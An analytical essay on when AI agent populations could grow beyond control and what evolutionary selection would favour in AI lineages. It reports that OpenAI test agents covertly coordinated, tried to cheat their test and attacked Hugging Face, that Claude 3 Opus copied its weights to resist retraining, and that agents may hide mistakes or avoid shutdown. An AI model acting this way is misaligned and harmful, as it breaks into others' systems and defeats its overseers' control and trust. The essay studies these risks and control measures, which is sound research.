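Communication can also become a bottleneck. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, useful work levels off as the population grows, perhaps because every result has to pass through one coordinator. With their illustrative numbers, the threshold rises only to about 550, but no threshold exists if β is below about 0.026, because adding instances then never raises the success probability to 20%. In another variant, useful work peaks at 1,500 instances and then falls as coordination takes up more effort. The population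 then grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 instances. This result applies only if surplus instances can't avoid congestion by staying idle or forming separate groups.

The equation also tracks the average population, which can be misleading because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for all instances at once. At 463 instances, one attempt in five succeeds. Four failures and one success multiply the population by 0.9 four times and by 1.4 once, which leaves about 425. The average holds steady only because a few lucky runs grow very large, as with the growth floor in Lo and Zhao's model. For a typical run to break even, the success probability would have to be about 24%, which takes about 1,900 instances. The gap between 463 and 1,900 is smaller if each interval brings smaller gains and losses.

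| Assumption | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| Original example | Above 463 |
| Each success adds 100 instances | Below about 170 |
| 20,000 machines | 570 to 4,800 |
| 10,000 machines | None |
| Loss rate rises by 1 point per 1,000 instances | 860 to 2,000 |
| Loss rate rises by 2 points per 1,000 instances | None |
| Typical run instead of the average | Above about 1,900 |
| Useful work levels off | Above 550 |
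| Useful work peaks at 1,500 instances | 761 to 2,610 |

The first row and the last two come from Crawley and Tanaka. The other rows are calculations that each change one part of their example. Most of the changes raise the threshold or limit growth, so the original example is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Evidence from small groups

The collaboration gain of 0.035 is within the range that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from the little public data available. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which an AI system must produce a working attack on a known software weakness. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula separately for five settings of how much the model reasons, and the collaboration gain, β, ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With the example's other values unchanged, the population threshold would be about 1,780 at the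 lowest β and 88 at the highest. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, extra agents helped much more, with β between 0.113 and 0.328.

Each of these curves is based on three data points, and OpenAI did not publish the number of trials. Many other curves would fit equally well up to 16 agents but differ widely beyond that. Neither benchmark requires the agents to install or recruit more agents, so neither measures p(N) itself.

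OpenAI deployed roughly 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, more than 600 times as many as the largest group in these cyber tests. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study by Zhan and colleagues that used up to 1,024 agents. Its pass rates rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, roughly as Crawley and Tanaka's formula predicts over a limited range, but the task was to reproduce software rather than to complete a cyber test. Crawley and Tanaka also cite research in which coordination overhead reduced or cancelled the benefit of extra agents.

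### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated "agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It and OpenAI's report both appeared on 26 August.

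OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. They joined to try to pass their test, often because the task OpenAI had given them was impossible to solve as intended.

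The number of agents on this message board grew from 53 three hours after the first message to about 1,200 within days. All of them came from OpenAI's own test runs. Agents joined when they came across the board, and more arrived after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting a running system as an addition, so by their definition the population grew. But it did not grow by self-replication, and it could recruit only agents that OpenAI had started. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity then fell sharply, even before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

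METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that received them passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

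A single discovery could also benefit everyone. After one agent found the first way to get data from Hugging Face and another shared it, the proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Crawley and Tanaka's assumption of proportional additions requires this kind of sharing, though these agents were looking for information rather than computers for new copies.

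Cooperation also wasted a lot of effort. Within hours, the agents found a way to cheat that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed the scoring system would reject it. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways around this imagined obstacle and had found no general solution by 13 July. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its investigators also used AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that their analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

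The incident offers some evidence that large numbers of agents cause bottlenecks, and that the agents can find ways to reduce them. The message board became so crowded that one agent proposed separate mailboxes, which others then copied. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

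Having more agents did not reliably make detection more likely. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents overloaded a shared service and led OpenAI's security staff to discover that agents had compromised it. The staff replaced the service, which erased an earlier message board. However, OpenAI did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following week, and they continued until 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack a day later.

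In Crawley and Tanaka's model, success depends only on how many instances are currently active, but discoveries can outlast the agents that made them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different AI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A small population that inherits such material might succeed as often as a large one without it. People would then have to remove what a population had learned as well as reduce it below the threshold.

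None of this gives a value for β, because nobody ran the same tasks with 100 agents and with 1,200 under otherwise equal conditions, and the agents were not trying to increase their numbers. The incident shows that over a thousand agents can coordinate without human direction, but this is not evidence that any population is near a threshold for growth.

### Raising population sizes gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose *population pacing*, in which a developer runs increasingly large groups of agents in a controlled environment and measures at each step how well they can gain access to computers. The developer must also estimate how many new instances that access could support and how quickly people would shut them down. The developer uses these figures to calculate the threshold and keeps its deployments below it. It must repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more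 capable agents have a lower threshold.

The measurements would require many runs and agents. In the example, going from 16 to 32 agents raises the probability of success only from 10.0% to 12.2%, and the expected difference would not reach twice its standard error without over 1,600 runs at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 140 runs at each size, but the larger groups alone would require some 36,000 agents in total. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this burden and still think that developers should take the measurements before deploying populations of an untested size.

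Even then, the estimate would be rough. If a developer observes ten successes in 100 runs with 16 agents, the standard error is three percentage points. Even if β were known exactly, a true rate of 7% would put the threshold at about 1,180 agents, and a rate of 13% would put it at about 176. A developer would therefore have to stay far below its best estimate. The method is more useful for finding out whether success rises with the number of agents, and for stopping an expansion if success rises faster than expected.

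Tests with large populations are themselves risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. A developer also needs to count the agents that work together, because the model's result depends on that number. If 10,000 agents were split into 625 groups of 16 that never communicated, each group would have only a 10% chance of success, and the population would shrink. But about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test found one another even though they were meant to work alone. Unless the separation between groups is very reliable, it is safest to assume that all agents that could reach each other belong to one population.

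One developer's limits also do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can run. If agents run by different operators could communicate, they could together exceed the threshold even if each operator stayed below it.

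## What behaviour selection would favour

Selection favours behaviour that makes a lineage grow faster than its competitors. For an AI lineage, that could mean helping people or deceiving them. Much depends on who decides how many copies each variant leaves, and writers about AI and evolution disagree mainly about this.

### The argument for selfish AI

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Hendrycks thinks an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in the same sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)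 even applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems, if those systems are harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes it easier to conclude that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming, because a spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work would count as selfish too.

Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, and adds that inheritance does not require copying. Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before, and companies imitate their rivals' successful products. He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

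change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its copies, and E is the average over all individuals. The covariance term measures selection, and the Δz term measures changes that arise in copying.

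Suppose half of a population of AI agents hide their mistakes (z = 1) and half report them (z = 0). Customers cannot tell the difference and prefer agents that seem to make fewer mistakes, so agents that hide mistakes leave an average of 1.2 copies and agents that report them leave 1.0. If copying is exact, Δz is zero. The covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the share of agents that hide mistakes rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers catch half of the agents that hide mistakes before they leave any copies, those agents leave only 0.6 on average and their share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Their share grows only if developers catch fewer than one in six of them.

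Hendrycks expects competition to weaken such checks. Companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI to beat their rivals, and managers who have seen no errors for months will stop looking for them. Some will also loosen the AI's rules, for instance replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also profit from breaking the law when it expects not to be caught.

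As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with the deep-learning systems that followed. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but nobody fully understands how its successors choose their moves. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that their systems have become more selfish, since modern chess programs do no more to preserve themselves than Deep Blue did.

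The argument's last step is that selection usually produces selfish traits. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are ready to mate again sooner, and infanticide accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to favour the following traits, some of them harmless.

| Trait | Why it could lead to more copies or fewer losses |
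|---|---|
| Being useful | Customers adopt systems that do good work |
| Seeming useful | People reward answers they believe to be right, so flattery and convenient omissions can pay |
| Self-preservation | Operators are less likely to switch off a system that is hard to do without |
| Power-seeking | Money, computers and influence help a system complete its tasks, which leads to wider adoption |
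| Deception | A system can hide behaviour that would lead people to replace it |
| Loose rules | The system has more ways to succeed |

One of Hendrycks's own examples, the evolution of web browsers through competition for users, suggests that these traits don't all work equally well. Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. This closely resembles the self-preservation he expects of AI, but users still left for Chrome, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Being hard to remove may have slowed its decline, but it did not make up for being a worse browser.

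### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, but argue that these conditions are too weak to support a prediction of selfishness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and calls the range of possibilities a Darwinian space. Wild animals are close to the fully Darwinian end of most of these dimensions, and AI models are further from it.

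| Dimension | Wild animals | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, with whole parts designed anew |
| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents | From any model whose methods developers can copy |
| Cause of success | Largely the animal's own traits | The model's traits, but also its owner's money |
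| Who selects | Nobody, except where mates choose | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct selection. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he shows that AI meets the conditions for it, the term covers all selection, including selection by people. When he argues that selection produces selfishness, his examples are animals that people did not breed, such as lions and parasites. Dogs also meet the conditions, and most breeds are gentle and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Hendrycks says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it greatly affects which traits are favoured. In terms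 of the Price equation, a breeder can change the covariance between a trait and fitness from positive to negative.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models. Domestication does not make an animal or an AI system safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and AI systems that an army selected for killing would also be domesticated, because the army would fully control their reproduction.

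Competition between companies doesn't have to make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses, and therefore more ways to fail, and because engineers understand it less well. But although breeders occasionally produced something harmful, such as a poisonous potato, they selected for traits they wanted for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA.

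The airline example works because a crash is public and kills customers. Customers get no such warning from an agent that hides its mistakes. If an agent earns money for its owner by cheating other people, the owner may even prefer it to an honest one. Customers cannot be relied on to select for safety in these cases, so the behaviour would become a reproductive disadvantage only if regulators or courts punished it. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on such enforcement, because they claim only that selfish systems have no clear advantage as long as people enforce criteria that count against them.

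They also consider whether an AI system that understands how people select might pretend to be docile. They answer that a system with a selfish reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretending cannot explain how selfishness first evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a system could also resist selection for unselfish reasons. In the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues described earlier, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights when it expected retraining to make it harmful. A system that did this would escape its breeders even if it only wanted to stay harmless.

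### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe the breeder and ecosystem scenarios in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that selection by people differs fundamentally from selection without them, but believe that even breeding could lead to a loss of control.

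Breeders have selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that do not help an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that allows people to control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

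Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that these programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But skill at programming and computer security, unlike skill at chess, is useful in other domains. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. These traits, which are useful in an employee, made the attack more effective, even though the agents were only trying to pass a test. Boudry may be right that ability does not bring a desire for power, but people can lose control of a system that has no such desire.

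Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on acquired traits and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. Systems can exchange ready-made parts as well. Rana and Singh (2026) write in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the three researchers regard adapters, fine-tuned versions and merges as genetic material. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and a merge combines the weights of several models. With either, a developer can give a model an ability that its own ancestors never had.

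Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of exchange makes AI less Darwinian, because natural selection acts more weakly on lineages that keep mixing. But the exchange can also spread a harmful trait quickly, much as bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species. If an adapter made models better at programming and also less likely to refuse dangerous requests, developers might add it to dozens of unrelated models within weeks.

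Once a company releases a model's weights, others can also select which traits its descendants have. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, as quoted by Boudry, compare this to ecology rather than husbandry. Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes created the many kinds of dog, and he thinks similar variety among AI breeders makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. He compares AI bred for harmful purposes to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive.

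The comparison with cigarettes is apt, but it weakens the reassurance, because it shows that AI can spread at people's expense without any blind selection, as long as those who choose it profit from harm to others. The distinction between breeding and blind selection does affect the remedy. A tax, a lawsuit or a change in public taste can alter what breeders select for, but wouldn't work directly on a population that nobody was breeding.

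The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests and that no agent copies itself outside the experiment. The program is clearly a breeder by his criterion. But the people who run it no longer choose individual parents and offspring, and if their tests reward something they did not intend, they may notice only after many generations.

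### What tests miss

Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral" (PNAS, July 2026) condensed these objections. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

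Boudry concedes the risk in *What Does AI Want?* but replies that dog breeders also had to judge animals by their appearance and behaviour. However, a vicious temperament that a breeder overlooks is limited to one dog and perhaps its puppies, whereas an AI developer may copy an overlooked flaw to every customer on the same day.

Imperfect tests also change what selection favours. In the earlier example, suppose developers catch half of the agents that hide their mistakes clumsily but only a tenth of those that do so skilfully. Clumsy agents then leave 0.6 copies each, honest agents 1.0 and skilful ones 1.08, so the tests eliminate clumsy concealment but leave skilful concealment with a small advantage. If the population starts with one skilful agent for every thousand honest ones, the two types will be equally common after about 90 generations.

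How long that takes depends on what counts as a generation. If developers select only when they release a new model, two or three times a year, 90 generations take decades, and better tests would probably end the advantage long before then. If agents pass on their own instructions and memories, and an operator copies the most successful agents every day, 90 generations take three months. So a developer could select its models carefully and still lose control of what evolves in the instructions and memories around them.

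Boudry argues that deception currently reduces an AI system's chances of being copied, because companies retrain models that deceive. He cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. The higher scores could mean that models deceive less, or that the tests have removed only the models that deceive clumsily. To tell which, developers would need evidence independent of the tests, such as failures that customers discover or research into models' internal workings.

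Boudry also doubts that language models deceive at all. In biology, a deceiver gains from the deception, as when a harmless moth survives because the markings on its wings frighten off birds. He argues that a deployed language model gains nothing, since its future spread does not depend on whom it fools. This claim is too strong, because if users rate flattering answers higher and developers train the model on those ratings, the weights that produce flattery persist. But this process rewards winning approval, and a model can flatter users very well without any tendency to resist shutdown. Of the traits on Hendrycks's list, seeming useful is therefore much better supported under present conditions than self-preservation.

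In their reply, Müller and his co-authors cite the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as signs that the ecosystem scenario is close. They acknowledge that the ability to replicate did not evolve in these cases. The experiments show that one condition for blind selection is nearly in place, but they provide no evidence about which behaviour such selection would favour.

### Instances, model families and companies

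Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". If Drexler is right, predictions about AI behaviour have to start from the unit that people or circumstances select.

Selection cannot act between instances if a company starts every one with the same weights and instructions and an empty memory. An instance that resisted shutdown might run for an extra hour, but the next one would start from the same files. Rana and Singh list what can make differences between instances heritable, including instructions, memories, adapters, tools and code. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an AI agent rewrites its own instructions and skills and updates its memory while it works. If operators copied such agents with their changes, agents that avoided shutdown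 or took computing time from others could become more common.

Resisting shutdown could be a disadvantage for a model family, meaning all instances of one model and its close relatives. Customers who want software they can switch off will choose a family whose instances shut down without trouble, so that family gains customers even though each instance loses some running time. Similarly, a worker honeybee that dies stinging an intruder can help its hive, and so its relatives, survive.

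When selection acts both among an operator's agents and between operators, the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two. Suppose two operators each run 100 agents that inherit their instructions. Some agents take more than their share of computing time, so they leave 10% more copies than fair agents under the same operator. But operators with many greedy agents do worse work and win fewer customers.

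| | Fair agents | Greedy agents | Greedy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A, before | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Operator A, after | 160 | 44 | 21.6% |
| Operator B, before | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Operator B, after | 20 | 88 | 81.5% |
| Both, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both, after | 180 | 132 | 42.3% |

The greedy share rises under both operators but falls in the population as a whole, because the operator with mostly fair agents grows much faster. The overall decline cannot continue indefinitely, because if greedy agents keep their 10% advantage, they will outnumber fair ones even under operator A after 15 generations. Operator A could prevent this by regularly restarting all its agents from one approved version, which would remove the differences between them.

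Companies are also subject to selection. A company whose AI earns more can buy more servers, so competition favours AI that makes money for its owner. That often means serving customers well, but it can also mean misleading them or harming third parties. Such competition does not imply that a model will protect itself, because a company benefits from being able to replace an old model with a better one.

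Some researchers ask whether people and AI could together become a unit of selection, as single cells did when they combined into animals. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that growing interdependence could lead to selection among such collectives. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes a real transition, which requires a clearly defined higher-level unit, from a mere change in how information is stored and passed on. Selection among collectives would favour AI that strengthened its own group, but this might be bad for the people in it, just as a body kills millions of its own cells every second even though cells benefit from being part of it.

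| What selection acts on | When it can act | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Instances pass on their own memories, instructions or code | Taking resources and avoiding shutdown |
| Adapter or other part | Developers share it between models | Improving models in ways that developers notice |
| Model family | Customers and developers choose between models | Pleasing whoever chooses, including by shutting down when told to |
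| Company | Companies grow or fail because of their AI | Earning money for the owner |

Hendrycks's prediction of self-preserving AI fits the first row best. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs fits model families, which are what developers mostly select today.

### Systems that design their successors

Everyone in this debate agrees that blind selection among freely copying AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this state feral, a term biologists use for domesticated animals that have escaped human control. *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication often leaves animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, but many have established themselves there anyway.

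An escaped AI lineage would start with the traits its developers had selected. As long as the lineage made only exact copies, a helpful model would remain helpful, although it might follow the instructions of whoever released it. The lineage's behaviour could evolve only if copies began to differ. Random errors are unlikely to produce useful differences, but the systems could design the changes themselves.

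Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution would then not be blind, even though people had lost control of it. An intelligent system could choose its successors' features, and they see no reason why it would leave this to trial and error. In the Price equation, the term with Δz includes these choices. In the earlier example, agents that hide their mistakes leave 1.2 copies each. If whoever designs the copies corrects this fault in one copy out of five, selection adds 4.5 percentage points to the share of these agents and the corrections subtract 10.9, so the share falls from 50% to 43.6%. It keeps falling towards zero in later generations, even though hiding mistakes still brings more copies. A designer with different aims could introduce the fault just as easily.

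The behaviour of a self-designing lineage would therefore depend mainly on its systems' goals, and we can infer little about those goals from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich mention another argument about how such systems might behave, but set it aside because it does not involve selection. Whatever a system's goal, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist and has more resources. A capable system might therefore protect itself even if none of its ancestors had competed for survival.

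Foresight would not stop selection between lineages. If some systems design their successors to do good work and others design theirs to spread, the lineages designed to spread will become more common, provided their designs succeed. Boudry and Friederich point out that people in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could, as an example of intelligence weakening natural selection. But birth control has been widespread for only a few generations, too few for selection to have had much effect. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing their own code thousands of times an hour. At that speed, selection might soon favour the lineages that still tried to multiply.

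For now, such speed is possible only for small changes. A system can rewrite its instructions in seconds, but training a capable successor takes weeks and a lot of computing power. A system could also deliberately switch off its own variation so that its successors would share its goals. Some of Hintze's small models switched off theirs by chance.

### Language models in a foraging world

A few experiments have put AI agents or simple programs into environments where they can reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares with patches of food. An agent used 2 units of energy for each step it moved, 1 for staying put, and 150 for producing an offspring, and it died if its energy reached zero. In some tests, agents could also share energy or kill other agents for theirs.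 The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not include survival or reproduction as a goal.

When Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents plenty of food, the agents reproduced and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. They ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, because the growing number of agents made it expensive, and they switched off attacking and sharing. They suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that "reproduce" was on a short list of permitted actions and the agents had enough food to do it.

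In another test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

The researchers also told agents to fetch a treasure. With a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path led through deadly poison, compliance fell to 33% for four models, including GPT-4o, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

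All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's 83% is compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. Even the effect of calling the situation a game is uncertain, since a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time if the wording had no effect.

More importantly, the experiment did not test selection. GPT-4o-mini's offspring had the same weights as their parents, so a population could grow without evolving. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' training text, and Boudry similarly says that models placed in a story continue it. The experiment does show that models differ in how readily they attack, share or risk destruction. If an environment copied the most successful agents regardless of which model they ran on, selection could act on those differences. Deployed AI systems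 rarely face such choices, and a company that found its model destroying a customer's other agents would be more likely to withdraw it than to make more copies.

### Programs that stopped stealing

Selection occurred in an experiment described in *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, September 2026). The experiment started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another. The two shared a memory in which either could read and overwrite the other, and each instruction used one unit of energy. The program with more energy ran faster. If it had 60 units and its partner had 20, for example, it had a 75% chance of executing the next instruction.

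The programs had no command for reproduction, so a program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. Programs that could do this emerged from the random bytes without design. Programs could also steal energy, but a fifth of what they took was lost. The table shows how a program's energy changes in one round if copying takes 11 instructions and a thief takes 16 units.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
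|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing brings in 12.8 units more than not stealing, whatever the partner does. But if both steal, each ends up with less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and standard models predict that stealing will outcompete not stealing when partners meet at random and remember nothing.

In the experiment, theft remained rare under those conditions. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the energy that copying requires. Two thieves drain each other's energy, so they run more slowly and often fail to finish copying themselves before a mutation damages them. Programs that don't steal save energy from round to round, up to a limit of 255 units. This lets them run faster, and they can sometimes overwrite a thief before it finishes its attack.

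Another experiment switched mutation off to test whether mutations alone kept theft rare. It started with 1% working replicators and 1% theft instructions scattered among random code. Thieves remained a minority, and they did significantly worse when they took 32 units of energy at a time instead of 16. When some places received more energy than others, populations in which programs met only their neighbours stayed energetic and complex, while those with random partners declined into simpler programs with less energy.

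This is a counterexample to the idea that selection without human control always favours the most aggressive behaviour. But the successful programs still reproduced by erasing their partners, and were thoroughly selfish by Hendrycks's definition. Jha and colleagues warn that "cooperation" here means only that a program does not destroy energy by stealing.

The result also depends on what a thief loses by stealing. Jha and colleagues report that inefficient stealing alone does not explain the result, but they excluded theft without any loss. An AI system that takes over a server can use nearly all of the server's computing power, so it might not suffer the same loss. The programs could steal only from one another, so a thief weakened the population in which its own copies had to reproduce. An AI lineage that harmed people would harm itself in a similar way only if it needed something they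 provided.

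## When dependence on humans favours helping them

When people do badly, an AI lineage that needs them does worse, but so do its competitors. Suppose one lineage spends a tenth of its resources on unpaid maintenance of the power grid, and the more reliable electricity lets every AI lineage make 20% more copies. If an instance would otherwise leave 1.5 copies per cycle of training and deployment, each instance of the helpful lineage leaves 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.62, while each instance of a rival that does nothing for people leaves 1.8. Both lineages gain, but the helpful one shrinks by 10% relative to its rival in every cycle. If they started out equal, the rival is ten times as large after 22 cycles.

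Economists call this a free-rider problem. A more valuable service would not solve it. If the electricity let every lineage make twice as many copies, the ratio between the two would still change at the same rate. Butler's argument that machines will treat us kindly because they need us therefore fails in its simple form. Lo and Zhao conclude that selection favours helping people only if people give more to the AI instances that help than to those that don't.

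### When all copies face the same risk

People could make that difference when they choose which instances to bring back after a shared failure. Lo and Zhao build on an older model of shared risk to show how this would affect selection. In that model, from Brennan and Lo's *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. On average, three generations out of four are sunny, and in those each valley nest yields three offspring and each plateau nest yields none. In a rainy generation the valley floods, so each plateau nest yields three offspring and each valley nest yields none. Each animal inherits a probability of choosing the valley.

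For a single animal, the valley is always the better choice. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, a type that always chose it grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million in 13 generations, while a type that chose it 75% of the time reached only about 31,000. Then it rained, and the type that always chose the valley died out. After 25 generations, the 75% type had 174 million members, and a type that chose the valley 90% of the time had 7 million.

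The average number of offspring is misleading here because each generation multiplies the population by a growth factor, and a single factor of zero wipes it out no matter how many good generations it has had. The average logarithm of the growth factor is a better guide because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. After many generations, the logarithm of the population's size has changed by roughly this average times the number of generations, so the type with the highest average logarithm almost certainly outnumbers the others eventually. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that investors use the same principle, known as the Kelly criterion, to decide how much to bet.

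If each nest had its own weather, about three quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation, and a type that always chose the valley would grow fastest. Mixing nest sites helps only because the whole population has the same weather.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents that must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards only the task in 80% of generations and only the rule in the other 20%, a lineage grows fastest when 80% of its instances do the task and 20% follow the rule. Each instance then earns a reward 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always did the task. But a lineage that always did the task would disappear the first time the environment rewarded the rule.

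### Helping people as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, a shared failure, such as a fault in a lineage's weights or a power interruption, occurs in each cycle with probability p. An instance either puts all its resources into copying or spends a fraction c of them on a service to people. Copies inherit the probability of providing this service. The *aligned share*, f, is the fraction of a lineage's instances that provide it.

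In a normal cycle, an instance that does not help leaves m copies. After a failure, each instance leaves h copies through the lineage's own efforts (self-restoration), and H more if people restore it. The *targeting accuracy*, s, is the probability that people restore an instance that helped. The probability that they restore one that did not help is 1 − s. At s = 0.5, whether an instance helped has no effect on its chance of being restored, and at s = 1 people restore every instance that helped and no others.

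| | Copies in a normal cycle | Average copies after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instance that helps | m × (1 − c) | h + s × H |
| Instance that does not help | m | h + (1 − s) × H |

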